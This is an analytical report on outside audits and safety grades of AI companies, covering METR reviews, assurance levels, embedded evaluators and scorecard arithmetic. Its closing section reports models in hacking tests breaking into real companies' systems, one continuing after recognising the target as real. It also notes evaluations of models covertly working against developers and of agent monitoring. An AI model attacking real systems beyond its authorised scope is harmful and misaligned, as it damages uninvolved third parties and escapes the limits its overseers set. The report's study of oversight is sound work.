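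The researchers agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were adequate. They could therefore describe the agents' conduct in great detail but say little about how the company had managed the risk, so their report is valuable evidence for a safety assessment of OpenAI but is not itself a safety assessment.

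The evidence improved as the work went on. OpenAI had planned for a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. A sample chosen this way can misrepresent what most of the agents were doing. The researchers pointed out the limitations in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. On the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. To check whether the data was complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They were satisfied that they had most of the relevant activity.

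They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and could request data from OpenAI's systems, but they could not search the systems themselves. Nor could they question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents because many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

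OpenAI had more control over this report than the four companies had over the Frontier Risk Report. It could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The researchers paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases, but readers can't check them against the originals. The researchers also edited the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They admit that some of their decisions were influenced by the risk that companies would stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, but they stand by their conclusions.

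### How much assurance does each case provide?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to take the company's word. Three of the paper's many co-authors work at METR and two at SaferAI, organisations whose own work the scale can be used to judge.

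| Level | Length | What the auditor relies on | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Tests through an outside connection to the model, company statements, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
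| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Repeats of some company tests, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Authority to examine anything, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
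| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all developers of the most capable systems. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues include AAL-4 because governments might need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

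They published the scale in January 2026, before most of METR's assessments, so the placements below are approximate.

| Assessment | Who set the scope | What the assessors saw | Company's control over publication | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's report, October 2025 | Anthropic, by writing the report | Unredacted drafts, internal critique, written and spoken answers | Reviewed METR's text for confidential information | AAL-1 |
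| Reviews of Anthropic's reports, March and May 2026 | Anthropic, by writing the reports | Five redacted passages, internal critique, more than two dozen answers | Kept the five passages private | AAL-1 |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | METR, by agreement with four companies | Internal models, raw reasoning, unpublished facts about internal use | Could redact its own information but not veto the report | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
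| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed on the questions | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, nine researchers | Could redact almost any non-public information | AAL-1 for the company, higher for the seven questions |

The Frontier Risk Report goes beyond AAL-1 because METR examined how companies use AI internally, not just one model. It falls short of AAL-2 because METR still relied on company statements for some important evidence, and because each company could withdraw if it disliked the direction of the work.

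The Hugging Face investigation is harder to place on the scale. The researchers worked from direct records of what the agents did, which is typical of AAL-2, but they had only six days and a narrow set of questions. Higher levels on the scale are meant for audits that are both deeper and broader, but this investigation was deep and narrow. A company could in principle advertise a high level for an audit that avoided its worst problems. Readers would therefore need to know an audit's scope as well as its level, and Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state both.

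They also argue that findings should expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true. This applies strongly to the Frontier Risk Report, which covers one month in early 2026, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its list of risk assessments, whose newest entry is dated 22 September 2026, contains no second Frontier Risk Report. METR has continued with narrower work, and its updates page lists reviews, published on 20 October and 5 November, of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as well as a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

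### Evaluators inside the company

The embedded evaluators that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised in September 2026 could remove some of the limits described above. An evaluator who works inside a company for months can investigate a surprising result without negotiating for another dataset.

The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information,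 not to approve entire reports. The conflict is hard to resolve because the information a company most wants to protect can also be relevant to judging how dangerous its model is.

On 15 October Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR that comes fairly close to its promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR marked only the redactions it considered highly relevant, so readers had no such signal.

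Some material remains off limits, including customer data, legally privileged documents and the models' architecture. Withholding the architecture could matter, since METR used information about it in the Frontier Risk Report to judge whether models could reason at length without writing their reasoning down. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks, because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. METR also keeps the team separate, so that even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. If the arrangement works as Anthropic describes, it could support conclusions at AAL-2, but not at AAL-3, which requires authority to examine anything.

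METR has the most generous terms of any evaluator at Anthropic. The company is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Anthropic pays its first named embedded evaluator, Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR is also investigating incidents in which Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

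On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they may receive unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records. This is more technical material than most outsiders have seen, but each agreement covers a limited task.

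METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests of model behaviour and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies how models work inside, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers and will publish some of what it learns.

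Critics focused on access to staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that employees can tell an assessor what it has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list.

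Even when an employee talks, the assessor may not be able to use the information. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which bar it from publishing anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. OpenAI can also redact evidence that supports a conclusion, though not simply because the finding is unfavourable.

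Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, remaining employees might reasonably hesitate to tell an assessor about a problem.

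thezvi welcomes the four projects as useful work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow, but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. In his view none of them covers the main task of an embedded evaluator, which is to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

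## How does evidence become a grade and a rank?

METR avoided ranking the companies it studied, but most public assessments end in a letter grade or a percentage, which is often all that people see. These scores separate the leading companies from the weakest fairly well. Differences between companies adjacent in the ranking, especially in the lower half, often depend on choices the assessor could reasonably have made differently.

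### From reviewers' letters to an overall score

For the summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute assigned its seven reviewers domains that matched their expertise, so not every reviewer graded every domain. In each assigned domain, a reviewer gave every company one letter grade and could add a short justification. The grading sheets describe absolute standards for the grades, so in principle all nine companies could pass or all could fail.

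Reviewers also decided how much weight to give each indicator. The governance domain has one indicator on company structure and three on whistleblowing. One reviewer might give the most weight to whether the company has a legal duty to put safety before profit, and another to how it treats staff who speak up. The Institute acknowledges a tension between this freedom and consistency. Experts can give little weight to an indicator they consider trivial, but readers can't tell how much each piece of evidence contributed to a grade.

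The Institute converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers (A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, and so on down to 0 for an F), averages them within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores with equal weight.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
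| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

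Anthropic's published score of 2.66 is slightly higher than the average of its letter grades, which are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3 and average 2.55. The Institute probably rounds down when it turns a domain average into a letter, so an average of 2.6 becomes a C+ (2.3) rather than a B- (2.7). The overall grades follow this pattern, since Anthropic received a C+ even though 2.66 is much closer to a B-. Rounding down would also explain why all nine published scores are higher than the letters alone would give.

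The report contains a few slips. OpenAI has a C in the table and a C+ in the text, both with a score of 2.28. The C is probably right, because a C+ starts at 2.3 and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported a C. According to the text, no company exceeds a C- for existential safety, but the highest grade in the table is a D+. The method summary mentions eight companies but lists nine, an error that the Future of Life Institute corrected on its website. None of these slips affects the scores, but someone who read only the text would think that OpenAI had kept its grade from the previous edition.

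### How much do the ranks depend on the weights?

Z.ai ranks fifth, only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud in sixth, and one reviewer could have reversed that order. If five reviewers graded a domain and one had given Alibaba Cloud a D- instead of an F, its overall score would have risen by 0.7 ÷ 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.02. The step from F to D- is worth 0.7, about twice any other step on the scale, so small disagreements matter most at the bottom of the ranking, where many grades are close to an F.

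The next table shows scores recalculated from the published letter grades. The middle column leaves out Current Harms, as a reader interested only in future catastrophes might. The last column weights each domain by its number of indicators, which ranges from four to ten. The Institute's table doesn't include exact domain scores, so these figures are approximate.

| Company | Published score | Six letters, equal weights | Without Current Harms | Weighted by number of indicators |
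|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.52 | 2.68 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.94 | 2.10 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Without Current Harms, xAI moves from seventh place to fifth. Its F in that domain partly reflects reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. The published overall scores allow a rough check on the new ranking. If the Institute does round letters down, without Current Harms xAI would score between 0.64 and 0.78, Z.ai between 0.66 and 0.72, and Alibaba Cloud between 0.64 and 0.70. The three companies would be almost level, and xAI might come fifth, sixth or seventh.

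The top four places are much more secure. In every domain, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is higher than Meta's, so almost any weighting would keep those four in the same order. Meta could fall behind Alibaba Cloud, which did better on current harms, but only if that domain counted for about 40% of the total.

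The domains have equal weight but different numbers of indicators, so indicators count unequally. If reviewers weighted every indicator within a domain equally, each of the four on safety frameworks would make up about 4% of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing less than 2%. One of those ten is whether the company answered the Institute's survey. On the same assumption, moving from an F to an A on that indicator would add about 0.07 to the overall score. That is several times the difference between the overall scores of Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not, so the survey alone could account for the difference.

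### Comparing one edition with the next

Axios reported that Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth since the winter 2025 edition and that xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. But the companies had started close together. In winter, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI 1.17, Z.ai 1.12, Meta 1.10, DeepSeek 1.02 and Alibaba Cloud 0.98. Only 0.07 separated fourth place from sixth, so a small improvement would have been enough for Meta to overtake xAI and Z.ai.

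Among the companies graded in both editions, only Meta's score rose, by 0.22. xAI's fell by 0.52. Alibaba Cloud moved up from eighth place to sixth even though its score fell from 0.98 to 0.87, because xAI's and DeepSeek's scores fell more. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C after losing 0.03 points, because its winter score of 2.31 had been just above the boundary.

Seven of the eight companies may have become less careful, or the panel may have become stricter. The governance grades suggest that a stricter panel is at least part of the explanation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek a D for governance. All three got an F in summer 2026, although the domain's four indicators had not changed. The companies could have got worse in those seven months, but a change in the panel's membership or expectations could also explain why so many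 grades fell together. Absolute standards are meant to keep grades comparable over time, but reviewers still have to interpret them and may expect more of companies as their models become more dangerous.

New indicators also make the comparison harder. The two added in summer 2026, one of which covers major incidents, are both in the Current Harms domain. Meta's grade there fell from a D+ to a D-, and reviewers mentioned its record on children's safety. Some of that record predates the winter edition, so the drop may partly reflect the new indicators. The survey also affects grades for information sharing. Meta answered it for the first time and rose from a D- to a D+ in that domain, while xAI stopped answering and fell from a C to a D. If reviewers weighted the domain's ten indicators equally, the survey could account for only about 0.4 points of either change, so other evidence probably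 mattered too.

### How much did the reviewers disagree?

The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can calculate inter-rater agreement, the degree to which reviewers graded the same evidence alike. This is a serious gap because an average can hide disagreement. Three reviewers who all give a C produce an average of 2.0, and so do three who give an A, a C and an F. The first grade is fairly solid, but replacing one reviewer could change the second substantially. Wang and colleagues, by comparison, published their two scorers' rate of agreement, so readers know how much interpretation went into the scores.

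The published figures prove that reviewers sometimes disagreed. Mistral got an F in five domains and a D- in the sixth. If every reviewer had given it an F in those five domains, its overall score would have been below 0.17, because a D- domain average can't reach 1.0. Its actual score was 0.33. In at least two of those five domains, some reviewers must therefore have given Mistral a D- or better while others gave it an F.

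Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+ in risk assessment, and the Institute reports that OpenAI leads. The reviewers' written comments are consistent with that ranking. One reviewer praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and for the ability to automate research, while two others praised the breadth of OpenAI's tests.

Different reviewers graded different domains, which also makes the domains harder to compare. The Institute calls existential safety the industry's weakest area. That may well be true, since its reviewers found no credible plans for controlling highly capable AI. But if the reviewers in that domain were strict, that would also have lowered every company's grade. The order of companies within the domain would be less affected, as long as the same people graded all of them.

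Confidentiality may make it easier for reviewers to grade a powerful company harshly. But the Institute could publish the highest and lowest grade for each company in each domain without naming the reviewers. With these grades and the exact domain averages, readers could see which differences between companies are larger than the differences between reviewers.

### AI Lab Watch: one author and seven weights

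AI Lab Watch is a scorecard in which one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, makes all the judgements. Stein-Perlman lists actions that companies could take to reduce extreme risks, looks for public information on whether they do, and gives each company a percentage in seven categories. AI Lab Watch (2025) publishes the weight of every category. These were the results on 13 July 2025 for five of the seven companies it covered.

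| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% |
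| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Weighted score** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** |

Readers can reproduce these scores, unlike the Institute's. Multiplying Anthropic's percentage in each category by the category's weight and adding the results gives 27%. Readers can also see where a score comes from. For example, almost all of Meta's 5% is for safety research. Those who disagree with the weights can change them. If all seven categories counted equally, the top three would keep their order, with Anthropic at 26%, Google DeepMind at 20% and OpenAI at 15%, while Meta and xAI would tie at 4%.

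Reproducible arithmetic doesn't make the underlying judgements reliable, and Stein-Perlman acknowledges this. On the site, he writes that he endorses the words more than the numbers and that the scores and weights are "largely judgment calls". In the discussion of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he said that he didn't feel great about the numbers and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site displayed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and conveyed real information, and that he knew of no good way to make them less prominent while keeping their value. Someone who had helped design the site added that the numbers helped readers find the interesting material, which was usually where companies differed most.

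Another reader called it silly to give percentages based on guesswork and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. The scores can show that Anthropic takes more of the recommended actions than Meta, but Anthropic's 27% doesn't measure how much of the risk it has dealt with. A percentage also looks more precise than a grade like C+, although both rest on human judgement.

A project run by one person is also fragile. According to the Future of Life Institute, Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025. The scorecard therefore can't reflect later changes, including Anthropic's new safety framework and Meta's attempts to improve. The Institute uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research and now has to add more recent papers itself.

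### Do the assessors agree with one another?

Five companies appear in all three of the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 index, SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch. The assessments date from slightly different times. The Institute published its scores on 17 July 2025, four days after the AI Lab Watch scores above. SaferAI's ratings cover a framework that xAI released in August.

| Company | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
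|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st (2.64) | 1st (34%) | 1st (27%) |
| OpenAI | 2nd (2.10) | 2nd (33%) | 3rd (17%) |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd (1.76) | 4th (20%) | 2nd (21%) |
| xAI | 4th (1.23) | 5th (16%) | 5th (3%) |
| Meta | 5th (1.06) | 3rd (21%) | 4th (5%) |

All three assessors rank Anthropic first and put OpenAI ahead of Meta and xAI. The five companies form ten pairs, and any two assessors agree on which company is better in eight of them. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because two random rankings would agree on at least eight pairs about 12% of the time. The assessors also rely on many of the same documents and partly on one another's work, so their rankings are not independent.

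Investors have faced the same problem for longer with ESG ratings, which score firms on their environmental, social and governance conduct. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 firms. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54 (1 would mean that two agencies' scores moved in perfect step). Credit ratings correlate at 0.99. One reason is that creditworthiness has a clear meaning, the probability that a borrower will default, while people disagree about what good ESG conduct is. Firms also have much more freedom over what they report about their ESG conduct. AI safety resembles ESG in both respects.

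The correlations between the three AI assessors are higher, from 0.72 to 0.92. But five companies are too few to conclude much, and a large gap between the best and worst companies makes a high correlation more likely.

The ESG study is more useful for its account of why raters disagree. Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, estimated how each agency combined its categories into a final rating, and divided the disagreement into three parts:

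- **Scope** (38%): agencies consider different subjects. One might include lobbying and another leave it out.
- **Measurement** (56%): agencies consider the same subject but assess it differently. One might judge working conditions by staff turnover and another by lawsuits.
- **Weight** (6%): agencies consider some subjects more important than others.

We can't assume these percentages apply to AI companies, but the same distinctions help explain the table above. Differences in scope probably account for much of the disagreement about Meta, which scores slightly above Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings and far below it in AI Lab Watch. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta's framework commits more explicitly to modelling risks and to monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's often uses wording that leaves the company discretion. The other two assessors look beyond frameworks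 and give credit for published safety research and for system cards.

Scope can't be the whole explanation, because assessors differ even about safety frameworks alone. In winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks a C+ and Meta's a D+. SaferAI scored Anthropic far above the other two, which were almost level. Different weights don't explain this well, because Anthropic scores higher than Google DeepMind under three of SaferAI's four headings and ties under the fourth, so almost any weighting leaves Anthropic ahead. The Institute's reviewers seem to have judged the same kind of commitment differently from SaferAI, although the two assessors may have read slightly different versions of the frameworks.

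Weights mattered least in the ESG study, and using equal weights hardly changed the order in AI Lab Watch. They are still the easiest thing to argue about, because assessors can write them down and critics can change them. An assessor who wants more reliable ranks would probably gain more from having several people score the same evidence and checking where their scores differ than from adjusting the weights.

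Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect. A firm that did well in one category tended to do well in the same agency's other categories, and this rater effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. The Institute's reviewers could show a similar effect if they grade several domains and already have an opinion of a company. Anthropic leads five of the six domains, which could reflect consistently better practices, a good reputation among reviewers, or both. The confidential grades would help separate these explanations, for example by showing whether a reviewer who was unusually generous to a company in one domain was also generous to it in others.

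In a later article, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argued that ESG ratings contain useful information even when they disagree, and opposed standardising them. A common standard would lock in an imperfect measure that firms could learn to manipulate. AI assessors might well agree more if they all adopted SaferAI's criteria, but readers would no longer see the difference between a company that publishes a lot of safety research, such as Google DeepMind, and one that makes firmer promises.

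## Does a higher grade mean a safer company?

A large difference in grades is reasonable evidence that the higher-graded company manages its risks more carefully, but much weaker evidence that its models are less dangerous. The companies with the best grades also build some of the most capable models, and a careful company with a very capable model could create more risk than a careless company with a weak one.

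A reader who judges a company's safety by its grade assumes that companies do what they report, that they report all their good practices, that the indicators cover the practices that matter most, and that better practices reduce the risk of harm. Each assumption is partly true.

### Do companies do what they report?

The Future of Life Institute takes official reports as truthful because it can't verify them, but its reviewers can sometimes compare a policy with a company's record, as they did for whistleblowing. Meta's policy scored reasonably well for quality, but the company was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which lowered its governance grade. The reviewers also cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind. They could make these comparisons only because the disputes had become public.

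A company can also be wrong about its own systems. In 2026 Anthropic told its models that certain hacking tests had no internet connection. The company believed this, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). If an assessor had asked beforehand whether the tests were connected to the internet, Anthropic would have said no in good faith.

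### What does silence mean?

The Institute also acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. One of its indicators is whether outsiders test a model before release. Z.ai said in the survey that it had commissioned no such tests, while the Institute found no public mention of any at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. All four got an F for risk assessment. That grade covers six indicators, so readers can't tell how much this one mattered, but Z.ai's frankness didn't visibly raise its grade.

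Here is a made-up example with three companies and ten yes-or-no practices. Company A has eight but has published evidence of only two. Company B has two and has published evidence of both. Company C has five and openly admits it lacks the other five.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practices it really has | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Score if silence counts as zero | 20% | 20% | 50% |
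| Score if the assessor leaves silence out | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Score as a range | 20–100% | 20–100% | 50% |

Companies A and B get the same result under every method because their public records are identical, so an assessor would need more evidence to tell them apart. The choice of method still matters because it changes how A and B compare with Company C and what each company gains by publishing.

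If assessors score silence as zero, companies gain by publishing good practices. Company A could raise its score from 20% to 80% by describing what it already does. But Company C gains nothing by admitting its five gaps, because it would score 50% either way. Wang and colleagues scored silence as zero in their study of the White House commitments.

If the assessor leaves undisclosed practices out of the score, companies gain by publishing only good news. Companies A and B come first based on two practices each, and Company C ranks lower because it was open about its weaknesses. A company could even improve its score by deleting an embarrassing document.

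A range shows the uncertainty but may not produce a ranking. A zero in Wang and colleagues' study doesn't rule out that a company kept its commitment, so OpenAI's range would be 83% to 100% and Apple's 13% to 100%. Most people would still guess that OpenAI did better, and they would probably be right, but the ranges alone wouldn't prove it. This method would also benefit Company B, because its range reaches as high as Company A's.

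The Institute's grading sheets contain a small example of a missing result. They list five scores for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro on HELM Safety, a set of safety tests from Stanford University. The published average of 0.87 covers only four of them and leaves out a 0.00 on social discrimination. With the zero included, the average would be 0.70, close to the 0.67 of Mistral's model, the lowest of the eight tested. Leaving it out may well be right, because that test counts only exact matches and a model could fail by answering in the wrong format, but the sheet includes no explanation.

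A company's silence about a practice is stronger evidence that it lacks the practice when most companies that have it disclose it. Suppose half of all companies have a practice, and those without it say nothing. If 80% of the companies with the practice disclose it, a silent company has about a 17% chance of having it. If only 20% disclose it, the chance is about 44%.

Rewards for outsiders who report vulnerabilities are probably close to the first case, because companies have reason to advertise them, and the security of model weights is closer to the second. Wang and colleagues also point out that companies may lack the authority to disclose information they have shared with governments or other companies. OpenAI told the Institute that some evaluators, including government testers, prefer to keep their full findings private. If a company discloses nothing, an assessor could therefore reasonably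 give it a zero for its reward programme and a range of possible scores for security.

The Institute sometimes interprets a lack of information in a company's favour. For its indicator on fine-tuning (further training that can remove a model's safeguards), it assumes that the public can't fine-tune a model or download its weights unless the company has published information about this. This is sensible because a public release is hard to miss.

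False reports mostly help companies that publish a lot. When assessors wrongly assume that a company lacks a safety practice because it hasn't published anything about it, the mistake mostly hurts companies that publish little. Both errors exaggerate the gap between the top and bottom of a ranking.

### Do the grades cover the right things?

Some indicators measure good practice only indirectly. The Institute records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe and controllable. A company could run excellent tests and still oppose a ban. Other indicators miss relevant work because of how the Institute defines them. For the indicator on independent review of safety evaluations, its staff wrote "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. METR had reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude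 Opus 4.6 in March, but the Institute's sheet was about the newer Claude Opus 4.7.

One reviewer criticised the companies' own definition of dangerous capabilities as too narrow and out of touch with real risks, including death. The Institute grades how companies assess risk, so if all the companies overlook the same danger, the best of them can still get a fairly good grade.

Benchmark results are a partial check on the grades, because they don't depend on what a company writes about its management. The Institute used four sets of benchmarks, none of which had results for Meta. Mistral came last on all four, as it did in the overall ranking. But Alibaba Cloud had the highest score on HELM Safety, and Z.ai had the highest on AIR-Bench, which measures the share of 5,694 risky requests that a model appropriately refuses. Z.ai scored 0.94 and Anthropic 0.86, although Anthropic's overall grade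 is far higher.

Both results can be true. Z.ai's model may refuse harmful requests very reliably while the company does little to find out whether the model could help make a biological weapon. A customer choosing a chatbot for a school might care more about the refusals, and a government worried about weapons might care more about the company's testing.

Even if the indicators were complete, nobody has shown that companies with higher grades cause less harm. There is good reason to expect some effect, because a company that finds a dangerous ability before release can add safeguards or delay the release. But the company has to act on what it finds. One reviewer objected to companies' reliance on studying their models' inner workings, saying that "detection is not prevention".

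Some practices that earn a better grade also carry risks. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and the Institute gives companies credit for this. It is good practice as long as the test environment is secure, but none of the six risk assessment indicators covers that security.

The Institute's report also warns of "safety-washing", in which companies promote their product as safer than the alternatives although the differences are marginal for the largest risks. A high place in the Institute's own ranking could serve this purpose. Anthropic could truthfully advertise that it came first, but first place came with a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety. (In its section on benchmarks, the Institute uses "safetywashing" differently, for mistaking an improvement in a model's capabilities for an improvement in its safety.)

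### What came to light after the summer 2026 grades

Soon after the Institute published its summer 2026 grades, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Some of the break-ins had happened before the Institute stopped collecting evidence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Earliest of Anthropic's incidents |
| May | Google's Gemini breaches three companies |
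| 3 June | The Institute stops collecting evidence and sends it to reviewers |
| 7 July | The Institute publishes the grades |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its test records and finds three incidents |
| End of July | The testing firm Irregular informs Google |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 18 September | Google confirms its case after a newspaper report |

Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests the security of AI systems, was involved in both companies' cases. In Anthropic's tests, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In one test, the fictional company had a name that matched a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional target, found the real company online and attacked it in four runs. It obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.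 According to Anthropic, the model identified the system as real in all four runs and continued the attack.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the package registry removed it. In the third, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because it had told the models that everything they could reach was simulated.

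Gemini guessed a password in one case and used login details it found in public repositories in the other two. Google says the model stopped in all three cases, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The company made sure the three victims knew but didn't announce the breaches, arguing that the model had done no damage. It confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal reported them.

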